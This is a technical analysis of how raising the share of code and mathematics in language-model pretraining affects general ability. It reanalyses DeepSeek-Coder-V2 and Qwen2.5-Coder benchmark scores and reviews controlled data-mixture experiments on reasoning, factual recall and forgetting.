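DeepSeek is the only developer that has trained a model at about 70% for a long time and then published its general scores beside those of a closely related model. Zhu and colleagues changed the training mixture after 4.2 trillion tokens and trained on 6 trillion more, 30% of them general text. They made two versions this way, a large one with 236 billion parameters and a small one, called Lite, with 16 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, 21 billion in the large model and 2.4 billion in Lite.

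The code corpus held 1.17 trillion tokens and the mathematics corpus 221 billion. The number of passes over each in the 6 trillion new tokens follows from the shares:

- code: 0.60 × 6 trillion = 3.6 trillion tokens, and 3.6 ÷ 1.17 = 3.1 passes
- mathematics: 0.10 × 6 trillion = 0.6 trillion tokens, and 0.6 ÷ 0.221 = 2.7 passes

The remaining 1.8 trillion tokens came from DeepSeek-V2's training data. Some of the code and mathematics was probably in that data too, so the number of passes may be a little higher. The specialised part of the new stage alone is 4.2 trillion tokens, so the cumulative share at the end is at least 41%.

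The 70% share of mathematics and code included some ordinary prose. About 185 billion tokens of the code corpus were text such as documentation files and discussions of bugs, and another 70 billion came from web pages about programming, which together make up 22% of that corpus. If DeepSeek sampled the corpus evenly, about 13% of all the new tokens were writing about code, in addition to the 30% that was general text. The mathematics came entirely from web pages, which also contain ordinary sentences. Two developers who both report a 70% share can therefore train their models on quite different amounts of prose.

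### What happened to the general scores

Zhu and colleagues compare each coding model with the general chat model of the same size. Accuracy and the win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 are in per cent, and MT-Bench and AlignBench are scored out of ten. CLUEWSC tests whether a model can tell what Chinese pronouns refer to, and AlignBench consists of open-ended questions in Chinese.

| Test | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Change | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Change |
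|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 48.1 | 61.2 | +13.1 | 79.7 | 83.9 | +4.2 |
| MMLU | 55.7 | 60.1 | +4.4 | 78.1 | 79.2 | +1.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 86.1 | 88.9 | +2.8 | 98.1 | 97.4 | −0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 73.4 | 77.4 | +4.0 | 92.3 | 92.8 | +0.5 |
| TriviaQA | 65.2 | 59.5 | −5.7 | 86.7 | 82.3 | −4.4 |
| NaturalQuestions | 35.5 | 30.8 | −4.7 | 53.4 | 47.5 | −5.9 |
| AGIEval | 42.8 | 28.7 | −14.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 | −1.4 |
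| CLUEWSC | 80.0 | 76.5 | −3.5 | 89.9 | 85.9 | −4.0 |
| C-Eval | 60.1 | 61.6 | +1.5 | 78.0 | 79.4 | +1.4 |
| CMMLU | 62.5 | 62.7 | +0.2 | 81.6 | 80.9 | −0.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 11.40 | 38.10 | +26.70 | 41.60 | 65.00 | +23.40 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 16.85 | 17.74 | +0.89 | 38.90 | 36.92 | −1.98 |
| MT-Bench | 7.37 | 7.81 | +0.44 | 8.97 | 8.77 | −0.20 |
| AlignBench | 6.02 | 6.83 | +0.81 | 7.91 | 7.84 | −0.07 |

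The small coding model beat its general counterpart on ten of the fourteen tests, and the large coding model beat its counterpart on five. Both coding models scored higher than their counterparts on BBH, MMLU and Arena-Hard, and lower on TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions.

Zhu and colleagues summarise the result as "comparable general language performance", and at the front of their report they support this with scores on MMLU, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlignBench, none of which tests closed-book recall. In the detailed discussion, they attribute the small model's gains on BBH and Arena-Hard to stronger reasoning, and its losses on tests like TriviaQA to a "relatively smaller amount of web data" in pre-training. For the large model, they note that Arena-Hard contains many questions on code, mathematics and reasoning, and that DeepSeek-V2 does slightly better on the other three writing tests, which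 they attribute to its general-purpose post-training. They do not discuss the large model's losses on TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions, or the small model's 14-point loss on AGIEval.

### Testing the explanation about web data

Comparing how much general text each model was trained on shows whether a shortage of web data can explain the losses. Let g be the fraction of general text in DeepSeek-V2's original mixture, which the DeepSeek-Coder-V2 report does not give. Each coding model was trained on (4.2g + 1.8) trillion tokens of general text. The general model was trained on 5.7g trillion at the small size and 8.1g trillion at the large size. The table shows two possible values of g, assuming that the small models used the same original mixture as the large ones.

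| Model | Tokens in total (trillions) | General text if g = 100% | General text if g = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 10.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Whatever the value of g, the small coding model was trained on at least 0.3 trillion more tokens of general text than DeepSeek-V2-Lite, yet it scored 5.7 points lower on TriviaQA. So the explanation fails for the small model if "relatively" refers to the amount of web data, though it could still be right if it refers to the proportion. The large coding model was trained on less general text than its counterpart, unless general text made up under half of DeepSeek-V2's original mixture, which is unlikely. Yet its losses are about the same size as the small model's.

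The amount of general text therefore looks like a minor factor. The 4.2 trillion tokens of code and mathematics may instead have overwritten some facts, or taken up room in the weights that facts would otherwise have used. The loss may also have happened in post-training.

### How close this is to a control run

DeepSeek-V2 is a much better comparison than anything in Xiaomi's table. It shares its first 4.2 trillion tokens of training with the coding model. DeepSeek-V2 then trained on another 3.9 trillion tokens of the old mixture, while the coding model trained on 6 trillion of the new one. Their architectures are nearly the same, their general text comes from the same collection, and Zhu and colleagues evaluated both with the same program. Three differences remain, and they affect the result in different ways.

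The most obvious difference is the number of training tokens. A proper control run would have trained on the old mixture up to 10.2 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek-V2 stopped at 8.1 trillion and the small version at 5.7 trillion. More training would probably have improved the general models, so the comparison favours the coding models. The switch probably did more harm than the table shows, and raised MMLU scores less. This matters most at the small size, where the coding model trained on nearly twice as many tokens as the general one.

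Post-training is a harder problem because it could have worked in either direction. All four models in the table are post-trained. Zhu and colleagues tuned the coding models on 20,000 code examples, 30,000 mathematics examples and a sample of DeepSeek-V2's general instructions, then ran reinforcement learning on about 40,000 code and mathematics prompts. This alone could have lowered recall. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary instruction tuning made models miss some questions they had previously answered correctly, especially about culture and general knowledge. DeepSeek-V2 was instruction-tuned too, so post-training can explain the gap only through differences between the two recipes. TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches an accepted one, so a model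 that has learned a wordier style could lose points without losing facts, although the five worked examples in each prompt should limit this.

Finally, DeepSeek also trained the small coding model to fill gaps in code, by moving a piece from the middle to the end in half of its documents. The large model did not have this training and lost about as much recall, so gap-filling is unlikely to be the main cause of the loss.

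Comparing base models would remove the effect of post-training. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives scores for the base versions of both DeepSeek coding models, but not for those of DeepSeek-V2. The large coding model scored 86.0% on HellaSwag and 83.7% on WinoGrande, up to 2.7 points behind four general models whose scores Qwen published, among them Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. On ARC-Challenge it scored 64.3%, between 4.5 and 8.1 points behind the same four. These results rule out a collapse of commonsense, but they cannot show a loss of two or three points, and they don't cover closed-book facts. DeepSeek released the base models' weights, so an outside group could run TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions on all four DeepSeek base models and settle the part of the question that concerns post-training.

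### Is "comparable" a fair word?

The average scores give some support to the claim that a 70% share does no harm. Across the ten tests that have an answer key, the large coding model scored 1.0 point lower than DeepSeek-V2 on average, and the small one 0.2 points lower than DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Those are small losses for a stage that made up 59% of the whole run and was 70% mathematics and code. At both sizes, exam scores rose or stayed nearly level in English and Chinese, except on AGIEval. The recall losses may be partly a result of post-training. A score of 82.3% on TriviaQA is also still high, so few users would notice the lost knowledge.

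The averages are less reassuring without BBH, the test that extra practice in mathematics and code is most likely to improve. On the other nine tests, the large model lost 1.6 points on average and the small one 1.7. Most of the gains come from reasoning tests, while the losses are concentrated in closed-book recall, where forgetting should appear first. Recall scores fell in all four comparisons, by 4.4 to 5.9 points. NaturalQuestions has about 3,600 test questions, so its losses are four to five times the standard error of the difference, too large to be noise. On TriviaQA, the large model's error rate rose from 13.3% to 17.7%, an increase of about a third. A proper control run would probably have widened these gaps, because the coding models had trained on more tokens.

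"Comparable" is therefore a fair description of exam scores at the large size, but not of factual recall, which falls at both sizes by too much to be chance. CLUEWSC scores also fall at both sizes, by 3.5 and 4.0 points, but that test has only about 300 questions, so drops of this size could be due to chance.

The small model's fall from 42.8% to 28.7% on AGIEval is probably a different kind of failure. MMLU and C-Eval are also exams, and its scores on both went up. AGIEval is the only test with an answer key that Zhu and colleagues ran without worked examples in the prompt. Harmon and colleagues saw a similar problem in Qwen's coding models. Without examples, a model might answer a general question and then continue with code that sometimes contained answers too, which made the actual answer hard to extract. Worked examples reduced the problem. If this is what happened on AGIEval, the small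 model kept its knowledge but got worse at answering a plain question, which an ordinary user would notice.

### Losses that an average hides

Qwen2.5-Coder allows a comparison between models without post-training. Hui and colleagues built it by continuing to pre-train Qwen2.5 on more than 5 trillion tokens, about 80% of them specialised, and write that it retained its general skills. Their evidence is that it beat other coding models. Comparing their base-model scores with those Qwen published for the original models gives a less favourable result.

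| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Change | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.2 | 68.0 | −6.2 | 83.3 | 79.1 | −4.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.0 | 40.1 | −4.9 | 55.1 | 50.4 | −4.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | 71.1 | 66.6 | −4.5 | 82.0 | 77.5 | −4.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 63.7 | 60.9 | −2.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 | +0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.4 | 50.6 | −5.8 | 57.8 | 54.2 | −3.6 |
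| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 72.9 | −3.0 | 82.0 | 80.8 | −1.2 |
| HellaSwag | 80.2 | 76.8 | −3.4 | 85.2 | 83.0 | −2.2 |

Thirteen of the fourteen scores fell. Both sets of scores come from the same company but were published separately, so differences in evaluation settings may explain some of the gap. The comparison tests only the weak form of the claim, and Qwen2.5-Coder does not seem to meet even that. DeepSeek's coding models did better on MMLU, perhaps because DeepSeek kept 30% general text and started from a checkpoint that was still improving.

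Changes in average scores also understate how many answers a model has lost. Harmon and colleagues argue that learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another, so they follow each question separately. Forgetting is the fraction of questions that the model got right before the new training and wrong after it, and backward transfer is the fraction that it got wrong before and right after. The new score is the old score minus forgetting plus backward transfer. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's gain of 1.1 points on MMLU could, for example, come from losing 1% of the answers and gaining 2.1%, or from losing 8% and gaining 9.1%. Zhu and colleagues do not publish the figures needed to tell which.

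Lucky guesses complicate the count, because a model that guesses right once and wrong the next time has not forgotten anything. For a test with k options per question, Harmon and colleagues estimate the fraction of questions that will go from right to wrong by luck alone as

lucky losses = (1 − accuracy before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The first part is the fraction of questions that the model originally guessed correctly. With four options, a model makes one lucky guess for every three unlucky ones. For the large DeepSeek models on MMLU, this gives 0.219 ÷ 3 × 0.208, or about 1.5% of the questions, and only losses beyond that would count as forgetting.

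Harmon and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, using 12 public benchmarks. They found low to moderate forgetting in every category they tested, and little backward transfer to general abilities. The mathematics models forgot significantly more than the coding models, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones. The method probably overstates forgetting somewhat, because the models chose their answers with some randomness, so the same model can answer a question differently on two attempts. All the questions were multiple choice, so the study does not cover free recall, where DeepSeek's coding models lost most.

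### From DeepSeek's models to MiMo-7B

DeepSeek's results give only limited support to Xiaomi's claim. Zhu and colleagues wrote that general performance was comparable, and from this Xiaomi expected that general ability would not be compromised, which is a stronger claim. DeepSeek's model also differs from MiMo-7B, a conventional 7-billion-parameter model. Nobody has tested a 70% stage against a control run on a model like MiMo-7B, and the Qwen2.5-Coder scores suggest that smaller models lose more general ability.

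Other differences make it reasonable to expect a smaller loss for Xiaomi's model than for DeepSeek's. Stage 2 lasted 4 trillion tokens and came after a much longer general stage, so MiMo-7B had been trained on several times as much general text as DeepSeek's models before the switch. Xiaomi also lowered the learning rate for stage 2, which should limit how much of the earlier training the new data can overwrite. However, DeepSeek's results give no reason to expect zero loss.

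Xiaomi has since used the approach for larger models. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-training recipe largely like MiMo-7B's. Xiaomi trained on 22 trillion tokens of general data, then on 4 trillion with more code and about 5% synthetic reasoning data, and on a final trillion with longer texts. The report doesn't give the specialised share for any of these stages. Xiaomi again judged general ability by comparing the finished base model with other companies' models, and calls the results competitive. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) lists the kinds of text used in pre-training but not their proportions, and describes a text stage followed by one that adds images, video and audio.

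## Setting the share of code and mathematics in the first stage

The first stage is usually the longest part of a staged run, and the developer has to choose its share of code and mathematics before deciding how far to raise that share later. The usual share of code has grown, from 4.5% in Llama 2 to 17% in Llama 3, according to *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025). *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical range at 10% to 30%.

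Researchers test the share of code by training small models from scratch, keeping each model's mixture constant throughout training and varying only the amount of code between models. They have found that code improves programming and that very large shares of it damage factual recall. They disagree about whether it improves reasoning, largely because they added different kinds of code and removed different kinds of text to make room for it.

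### Two ways to add code

Raising the share of code in a run of fixed length also lowers the amount of text, so a worse score could come from either change. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, separated the two with a pair of designs. In the fixed-total design, every model trains on the same number of tokens, and each token of code displaces a token of text. In the added-code design, every model trains on the same amount of text and the code comes on top, so the run gets longer as the share of code, m, goes up:

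total tokens = text tokens ÷ (1 − m)

Petty and colleagues trained models of 374 million parameters on English web pages and code from GitHub. The table gives the token counts in billions.

| Share of code | Fixed total: text | Fixed total: code | Added code: text | Added code: code | Added code: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 132 | 0 | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| 25% | 99 | 33 | 132 | 44 | 176 |
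| 50% | 66 | 66 | 132 | 132 | 264 |
| 90% | 13 | 119 | not tried | not tried | not tried |

They trained five models for each mixture, each with a different random seed. For the added-code design, they also trained text-only models on the same total number of tokens, because training on more tokens can improve a model whatever the tokens contain.

The fixed-total design addresses how to use a set amount of computing, which is the question most developers face. The added-code design helps explain the result. If scores fall even though the model has seen as much text as before, a shortage of text cannot be the whole cause.

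### Evidence that code improves reasoning

Early evidence for including code came from *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared an existing model of 2.6 billion parameters, trained almost entirely on Chinese text, with a new model of the same size trained on similar text plus about 50 gigabytes of Python. The new model did better on all six reasoning tests, four of which had nothing to do with programming. Its accuracy was 36.1% on analogies, compared with 32.2% for the existing model, and 28.7% on questions from China's judicial examination, compared with 27.0%. It also beat a text-only model five times its size on five of the six tests.

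These gains are weaker than they look. Scores on the logic test are all multiples of 1/22, so the improvement from 36.4% to 40.9% is probably one more correct answer out of 22. Petty and colleagues point out that the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only model on about 26.5 billion. The design is therefore close to the added-code one, but it has no text-only model trained on as many tokens, so the extra training alone could have produced some of the gains. Ma and colleagues also found that on a reading test where the model must copy an answer out of a passage, its score for overlap with the right answer fell from 15.3 to 8.7.

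Aryabumi and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment with the fixed-total design. They trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the mixture. They measured reasoning with 11 language tests, such as completing sentences and working out what pronouns refer to, and recall with TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions. The changes below are relative to the score of the model trained without code, so a fall of 3.4% would turn a score of 20.0% into 19.3%.

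| Share of code | Language reasoning | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | roughly maintained | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

Reasoning was best at 25% code, while recall was best with no code and fell faster as the share grew. Programming scores rose linearly with the share of code, and the model trained only on code scored 2.6 times as high as the model at 25%. The nearest shares tested were 0% and 50%, so the true peak for reasoning could be well to either side of 25%.

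In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected the sizes, architectures and data mixtures of 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024. For each of a dozen common tests, they trained a statistical model to predict the score from those features, then measured how much each feature changed the prediction. Code shares above 20% to 25% of the training data were associated with higher scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and lower scores on language tests such as HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. They concluded that 15% to 25% code balances programming and language performance.

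That range is a compromise between language tests and programming. For language tests alone, Liu and colleagues estimate that the best share is lower, at about 8%. They checked both figures by training models of 460 million parameters on several mixtures, and the results largely agreed. However, they trained each model on only 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the run for which they had planned the learning rate. The share of code also did not improve their predictions for GSM8K, where the shares of books and reference works were more useful.

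The pooled estimate is limited because it compares models from different developers. Liu and colleagues could adjust for model size and number of tokens, but not for everything else that varied with the share of code.

### Evidence that code costs language and knowledge

Petty and colleagues found that, in the same models, a larger share of code raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others. For each test, they fitted a straight line to the scores against the share of code. The table gives the slope of each line as the predicted change in accuracy, in percentage points, when code goes from 0% to 100% of the mixture. Dividing by four gives the predicted effect of a 25% share.

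| Test | Fixed total | Added code |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with five-digit numbers | +12.1 | +39.7 |
| Turning unfamiliar sentence structures into logical formulas | +14.7 | +16.5 |
| Turning active sentences into passive ones | −41.6 | −26.3 |
| Finding the part that several words share | −9.3 | −4.9 |
| Simple general knowledge | −8.4 | −9.7 |
| Working out what a speaker implies | −1.3 | +0.6 |

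More code improved scores on tasks whose answers look like code or numbers, and lowered scores on tasks that depend on grammar, word structure or facts about the world. When the total amount of training data was held fixed, arithmetic scores rose until code reached 40% to 50% of the mixture and then tended to fall, a peak that a straight-line fit does not show.

General knowledge fell by about as much when the amount of text stayed constant as when code displaced it, so a shortage of text does not explain the loss. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-Coder-V2, whose smaller version had seen at least as much general text as its counterpart but recalled fewer facts. Petty and colleagues suggest that the proportion of text matters as well as the amount, because a model that sees relatively little language learns fewer of the habits that language tasks need. The evidence is thin at this scale,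 though, because the models knew little to begin with. Even with no code in training, their accuracy was about 25% on questions as easy as how many legs a horse has.

The text-only models also got worse at turning active sentences into passive ones as their runs grew longer, with a slope of −19.3. Some of the loss on this task in the added-code design may therefore come from longer training. The models with code still did worse than text-only models trained for the same length.

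Petty and colleagues also looked at the non-programming tasks in BIG-Bench, the collection of 204 tasks from which BBH takes its hardest. They compared the slopes with those they got by randomly shuffling the shares of code. On multiple-choice tasks in the fixed-total design, code significantly widened the spread of results and raised the slopes of the quarter of tasks that gained most, but it did not significantly raise the average. They conclude that code helps on balance, but the statistics support the narrower claim that code makes a model's performance more uneven across tasks.

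Commonsense tests are harder to summarise because their scores do not rise and fall together. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures each, with code at 25%, 35% or 45%, for a reported 12 billion and 52 billion tokens. A mixture that improved one commonsense test often worsened others. In the smaller models, WinoGrande's average correlation with the other commonsense tests was −0.18, on a scale from −1 (opposite movement) to +1 (identical movement). A developer who checks only HellaSwag could therefore miss a loss on another commonsense test.

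The experiment is less useful for choosing the share of code. As code rose from 25% to 45%, Fan and colleagues cut web pages from 65% to 25% and raised curated text, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, from 10% to 30%. A change in a commonsense score could come from any of these three changes. They also tested only three levels of code, none below 25%, so they could not have found a peak as low as the 8% that Liu and colleagues estimate.

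In their experiments, instruction tuning barely changed how the nine mixtures ranked on HellaSwag. The correlation between scores before and after tuning was 0.99 at both sizes. For PIQA, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.71. At least on these tests, a developer cannot count on instruction tuning to make up for a poor mixture.

### Removing pure code or mathematics

Zhao and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had credited code with gains that came from the explanations around it. They built a collection of about 10 trillion tokens and sorted it into seven domains: web pages, books, Wikipedia, multilingual text, mathematics and two kinds of code. Pure code consists of standalone programs, mostly from GitHub, with comments and instructions removed. Mixed code comes mostly from web pages and notebooks in which short programs alternate with explanation, often about mathematics, finance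 or science. The mathematics domain contains proofs, derivations and problems with solutions.

They then trained three mixture-of-experts models, one on all the data, one without pure code and one without mathematics. All three runs used the same number of tokens, with the remaining domains increased in proportion to replace what was removed. The collection holds 10 trillion tokens, but the runs were much shorter. Each lasted 24,000 steps with 2,048 sequences per step, or about 0.2 trillion tokens if each sequence held 4,096 tokens, a common length.

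The model with pure code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics tests, on average, than the model without it (all figures here are relative changes). The difference was negligible on GSM8K (+0.4%) and small on a set of Chinese school problems (−3%), but on harder tests the model with code scored 22.64% lower (MATH) and 47.16% lower (OlympiadBench). It also scored slightly lower on commonsense tests, by 2.11% on PIQA and 2.39% on HellaSwag.

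How Zhao and colleagues refilled the token budget after removing code affects what the 14.38% means. Suppose pure code makes up 20% of a mixture and mathematics 10%. Removing the code and scaling up the rest multiplies every other domain by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, so mathematics rises to 12.5%. The model without code then sees a quarter more mathematics, and would probably do better at it even if code did no harm. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they are measuring the effect of substituting one kind of data for another, and that using more tokens for code leaves fewer for mathematics. The loss is real for a developer with a fixed token budget who shrinks every domain equally, but a developer who makes room for code by cutting only web pages may not see it.

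Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other models, and the loss was much smaller. The table gives the plain average of each model's scores on seven or eight mathematics tests, in per cent.

| Model | All data | Without pure code | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 32 experts | 33.8 | 35.9 | 17.9 |
| Mixture of 16 experts | 30.4 | 31.3 | 16.6 |
| Conventional, 5 billion parameters | 42.5 | 43.9 | 26.9 |
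| Conventional, 1 billion parameters | 24.1 | 25.4 | 11.3 |

Pure code lowered the average by 0.9 to 2.1 points, a relative drop of 3% to 6%. The average fell in all four models, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the drop is much smaller than 14%. The claim that code hurts most on the hardest problems is also poorly supported. With code, all four models scored 2.8 to 7.4 points lower on 500 problems from MATH but higher on OlympiadBench, which is harder.

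The effects on general ability are small but fairly consistent. In the 16-expert model and the two conventional ones, HellaSwag scores were 1.2 to 1.7 points lower with pure code in the mixture. With about 10,000 questions and accuracy near 60%, a gap has to reach about 1.4 points to be distinguishable from chance, so each result is borderline, but the three together are more convincing. On MMLU, the 5-billion-parameter model lost 1.8 points and the 1-billion-parameter model lost 5.7. Zhao and colleagues did not run a closed-book test such as TriviaQA, where Aryabumi and colleagues found the steepest losses.

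Mathematics data had a much larger effect on mathematics tests, where the average score fell by 37% to 53% without it in these four models. In the main comparison, it also raised scores on competitive programming problems from the website CodeForces by 37.11%. It lowered scores by 17.30% on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about what a program does, and by 2.94% on HellaSwag.

Only some of these results held in the other four models. All four scored 1.0 to 4.8 points higher on CruxEval with mathematics, but their CodeForces scores did not consistently improve. HellaSwag scores again fell by about 1.5 points in the same three models as before. MMLU hardly changed in either conventional model. Mathematics therefore seems to harm knowledge of exam subjects less than pure code does, but Zhao and colleagues do not give the two domains' shares of the mixture, so the harm per token can't be calculated.

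Their experiment only compares a mixture with mathematics against one without it. None of these studies raised the share of mathematics in steps, as Aryabumi and colleagues did for code, so they give no estimate for mathematics comparable to the 15% to 25% for code.

### Code mixed with explanation

Zhao and colleagues argue from the loss on mathematics that pure code does not improve reasoning in general. They attribute the gains in earlier studies to text that combines code or mathematics with explanation. Every run included code mixed with explanation, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding standalone programs to training data that already contains explained code.

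Part of the argument is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues never trained a model without the mixed code and so did not measure how much it contributes. Their finding that pure code adds little to reasoning is compatible with their explanation, but also with the possibility that neither kind of code helps much.

Other experiments give the idea some support. Aryabumi and colleagues trained models on 200 billion tokens of only code and then replaced part of it. Swapping 20% for web formats such as Markdown and HTML, which contain a lot of ordinary prose, raised language reasoning by 2.8%. Swapping 15% for programming discussions, notebooks and records of software problems raised it by 6.3%. Both swaps lowered programming scores. A model trained only on code may benefit from any natural language, so these results are weaker evidence about mixtures that already contain plenty of text.

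The largest gain in that series came when Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 10% of the code with Python problems that another model had written and a program had checked. Language reasoning improved by 9% and programming by 44.9%. The run repeated this material about six times because there were only 3.2 billion tokens of it. The quality of the code seems to matter at least as much as whether explanation surrounds it.

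The difference in data may also explain why Petty and colleagues found that code improved arithmetic, while Zhao and colleagues found that it lowered mathematics scores. Petty's mixture had no dedicated mathematics, so code was a good source of training on numbers and symbols. Zhao's mixture had plenty, and code replaced some of it with material that was less useful for learning mathematics.

Zhao and colleagues tested a way to get more benefit from mathematical training data without raising its share. They trained a small classifier to distinguish code from ordinary web text, then used it to pick out mathematical documents with a code-like layout, such as numbered steps, indented cases and checks at the end. These documents replaced an equal amount of the existing mathematics. The average mathematics score rose by 17.56% and the MATH score by 23.17%, but the GSM8K score fell by 6.29% and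 programming scores by about 1%. The chosen documents were several times longer than typical ones, so length may account for some of the gain. Zhao and colleagues tried only one level of replacement and do not claim that more would be better.

"Code" is too broad a category for developers to set a single share for it. A mixture with 20% code from tutorials and notebooks contains far more ordinary language than one with 20% code from source files with the comments removed. The first mixture probably reduces general language ability less, though nobody has compared the two directly at the same share.

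### Why knowledge and reasoning favour different mixtures

The best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training tokens, which developers call the compute-optimal division, depends on the ability in question. Liu and colleagues fitted the same formula to each test separately, with model size and number of tokens as its only inputs. It accounted for 85% of the variation between models on GSM8K and 80% on HellaSwag, but only 61% on HumanEval and 29% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The effects of model size and number of tokens also differed between tests.

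Aryabumi and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they repeated their training runs on the same number of tokens with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, about six times as large. Language reasoning improved by only 5% to 9%, while factual recall nearly tripled. The small model was trained on the same facts but apparently lacked the capacity to store them, while its reasoning did not depend much on capacity.

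The share of code affects recall and reasoning differently. To recall facts, a model needs general text to learn them from and enough weights to store them. A large share of code reduces the amount of general text and may compete for the weights. The reasoning that these tests measure improves with a moderate share of code and then stops improving, so raising the share further weakens recall and improves only programming.

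Code may also reduce language ability more in larger models. At 2.8 billion parameters, the runs that ended with mostly text beat a run with 50% code throughout by 6% to 7% on language tasks, but fell 43% to 46% behind it on programming. Aryabumi and colleagues conclude that this trade-off grows with model size. One possible reason is that a larger model can retain more of its training data, so it loses more when code replaces text. A share of code that appears harmless at 470 million parameters may therefore reduce language ability at 70 billion.

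### From constant mixtures to staged ones

All of these shares come from mixtures that did not change during training. Aryabumi and colleagues also trained models in two halves of 200 billion tokens each, which shows how much the order matters. Two of the runs started with a lot of code and then switched to text with 10% code. The changes in reasoning are relative to a model trained only on text, at 470 million parameters.

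| Run | Code in first half | Code in second half | Cumulative share of code | Language reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% | +3.2% |
| Balanced, then text | 50% | 10% | 30% | +8.2% |
| Code, then text | 100% | 10% | 55% | +8.8% |

The run that began with only code had the highest cumulative share and the best reasoning. On factual recall, the run that went from a balanced mixture to text beat the balanced run by 22.2% and the text-only model by 4.1%, although it trained on only 280 billion tokens of text, compared with 400 billion for the text-only model. The published recall percentages for the run that began with code contradict one another, so its recall results are unclear.

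The same cumulative share can therefore produce quite different models. In these runs, general ability depended heavily on the mixture in the second half, which was mostly text. That is discouraging for a schedule that reverses this order by putting code and mathematics last. Ma and colleagues also compared a falling share of code with a rising one, but only during instruction tuning. The falling share led to better results on programming and worse results on science questions and analogies.

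Aryabumi and colleagues directly tested adding code late in training, during a mid-training stage they call a cooldown. They started from their balanced-then-text model, which had 470 million parameters and had trained on 400 billion tokens, and trained it on 40 billion more while the learning rate fell linearly almost to zero. They trained one copy on high-quality text, mathematics and instruction data, and another on a similar mixture with 20% code. The results are relative to the model before the cooldown.

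| Ability | Cooldown without code | Cooldown with 20% code |
|---|---|---|
| Language reasoning | no gain | +3.6% |
| Factual recall | +3.1% | +10.1% |
| Programming | no gain | +20% |

Results were better with late code on every measure, including recall, which constant mixtures with 25% code had made worse. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a developer can add code at the end without harming general ability. The comparison is well controlled because the two copies differed only in their data.

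The test compared 20% code with none, so it shows that some late code is better than none, but not whether 70% is better than 20%. The previous 200 billion tokens had contained 10% code, so the copy trained without code lost a domain that the earlier mixture had included. Recall scores were also low at this model size (they nearly tripled in the larger model), so a few extra correct answers make a large relative change.

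Aryabumi and colleagues also had another language model compare each copy's answers to 200 open-ended prompts with those of the model before the cooldown. The copy with code won 52.3% of the time and the copy without code 48.2%, a difference of about eight prompts, which could easily be chance.

Constant mixtures predict the direction of a trade-off in a staged run better than they predict its size. A model that trains on 75% code from the start of a 200-billion-token run sees only 50 billion tokens of text, and its 31% fall in recall comes mainly from facts it never learned. A model that enters a late stage after trillions of tokens of general text has already learned those facts but may forget them, and a constant-mixture run cannot measure that forgetting. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 lost between 5% and 13% of its recall in relative terms after its 70% stage, much less than the constant mixture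 suggests.

The results apply more directly to the first stage, where the mixture stays the same for a long time. Even there, the developer should count the code that will come later. Suppose the first stage has 20 trillion tokens with 15% code, and a second stage has 4 trillion with 60%. The run then contains 3 trillion plus 2.4 trillion tokens of code, a cumulative share of 22.5%. With 25% code in the first stage, that share would be 30.8%, above the range that Liu and colleagues found to balance language and programming. Their estimate covers all of each model's training data, so a developer who plans a code-heavy late stage has good reason to start near the bottom of the range, or a little below it.

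## Deciding how far to raise the share

Raising the share of mathematics and code in a late stage means cutting its general text. In published experiments, removing all general text severely damages general language ability, and keeping 20% prevents much of that damage but not all of it. The experiments do not establish a mix that avoids the damage entirely, partly because few include a control run and partly because loss and test scores lead to different conclusions.

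### How retained general text limits forgetting

Updates from mathematics and code also change weights that the model uses for general text, and only the general text left in the mixture can correct any harm this does. If the model gets worse at predicting general text, the gradient from that text usually grows, and a larger part of each update goes toward restoring that ability. Researchers use the term replay for earlier data kept in the mixture for this purpose.

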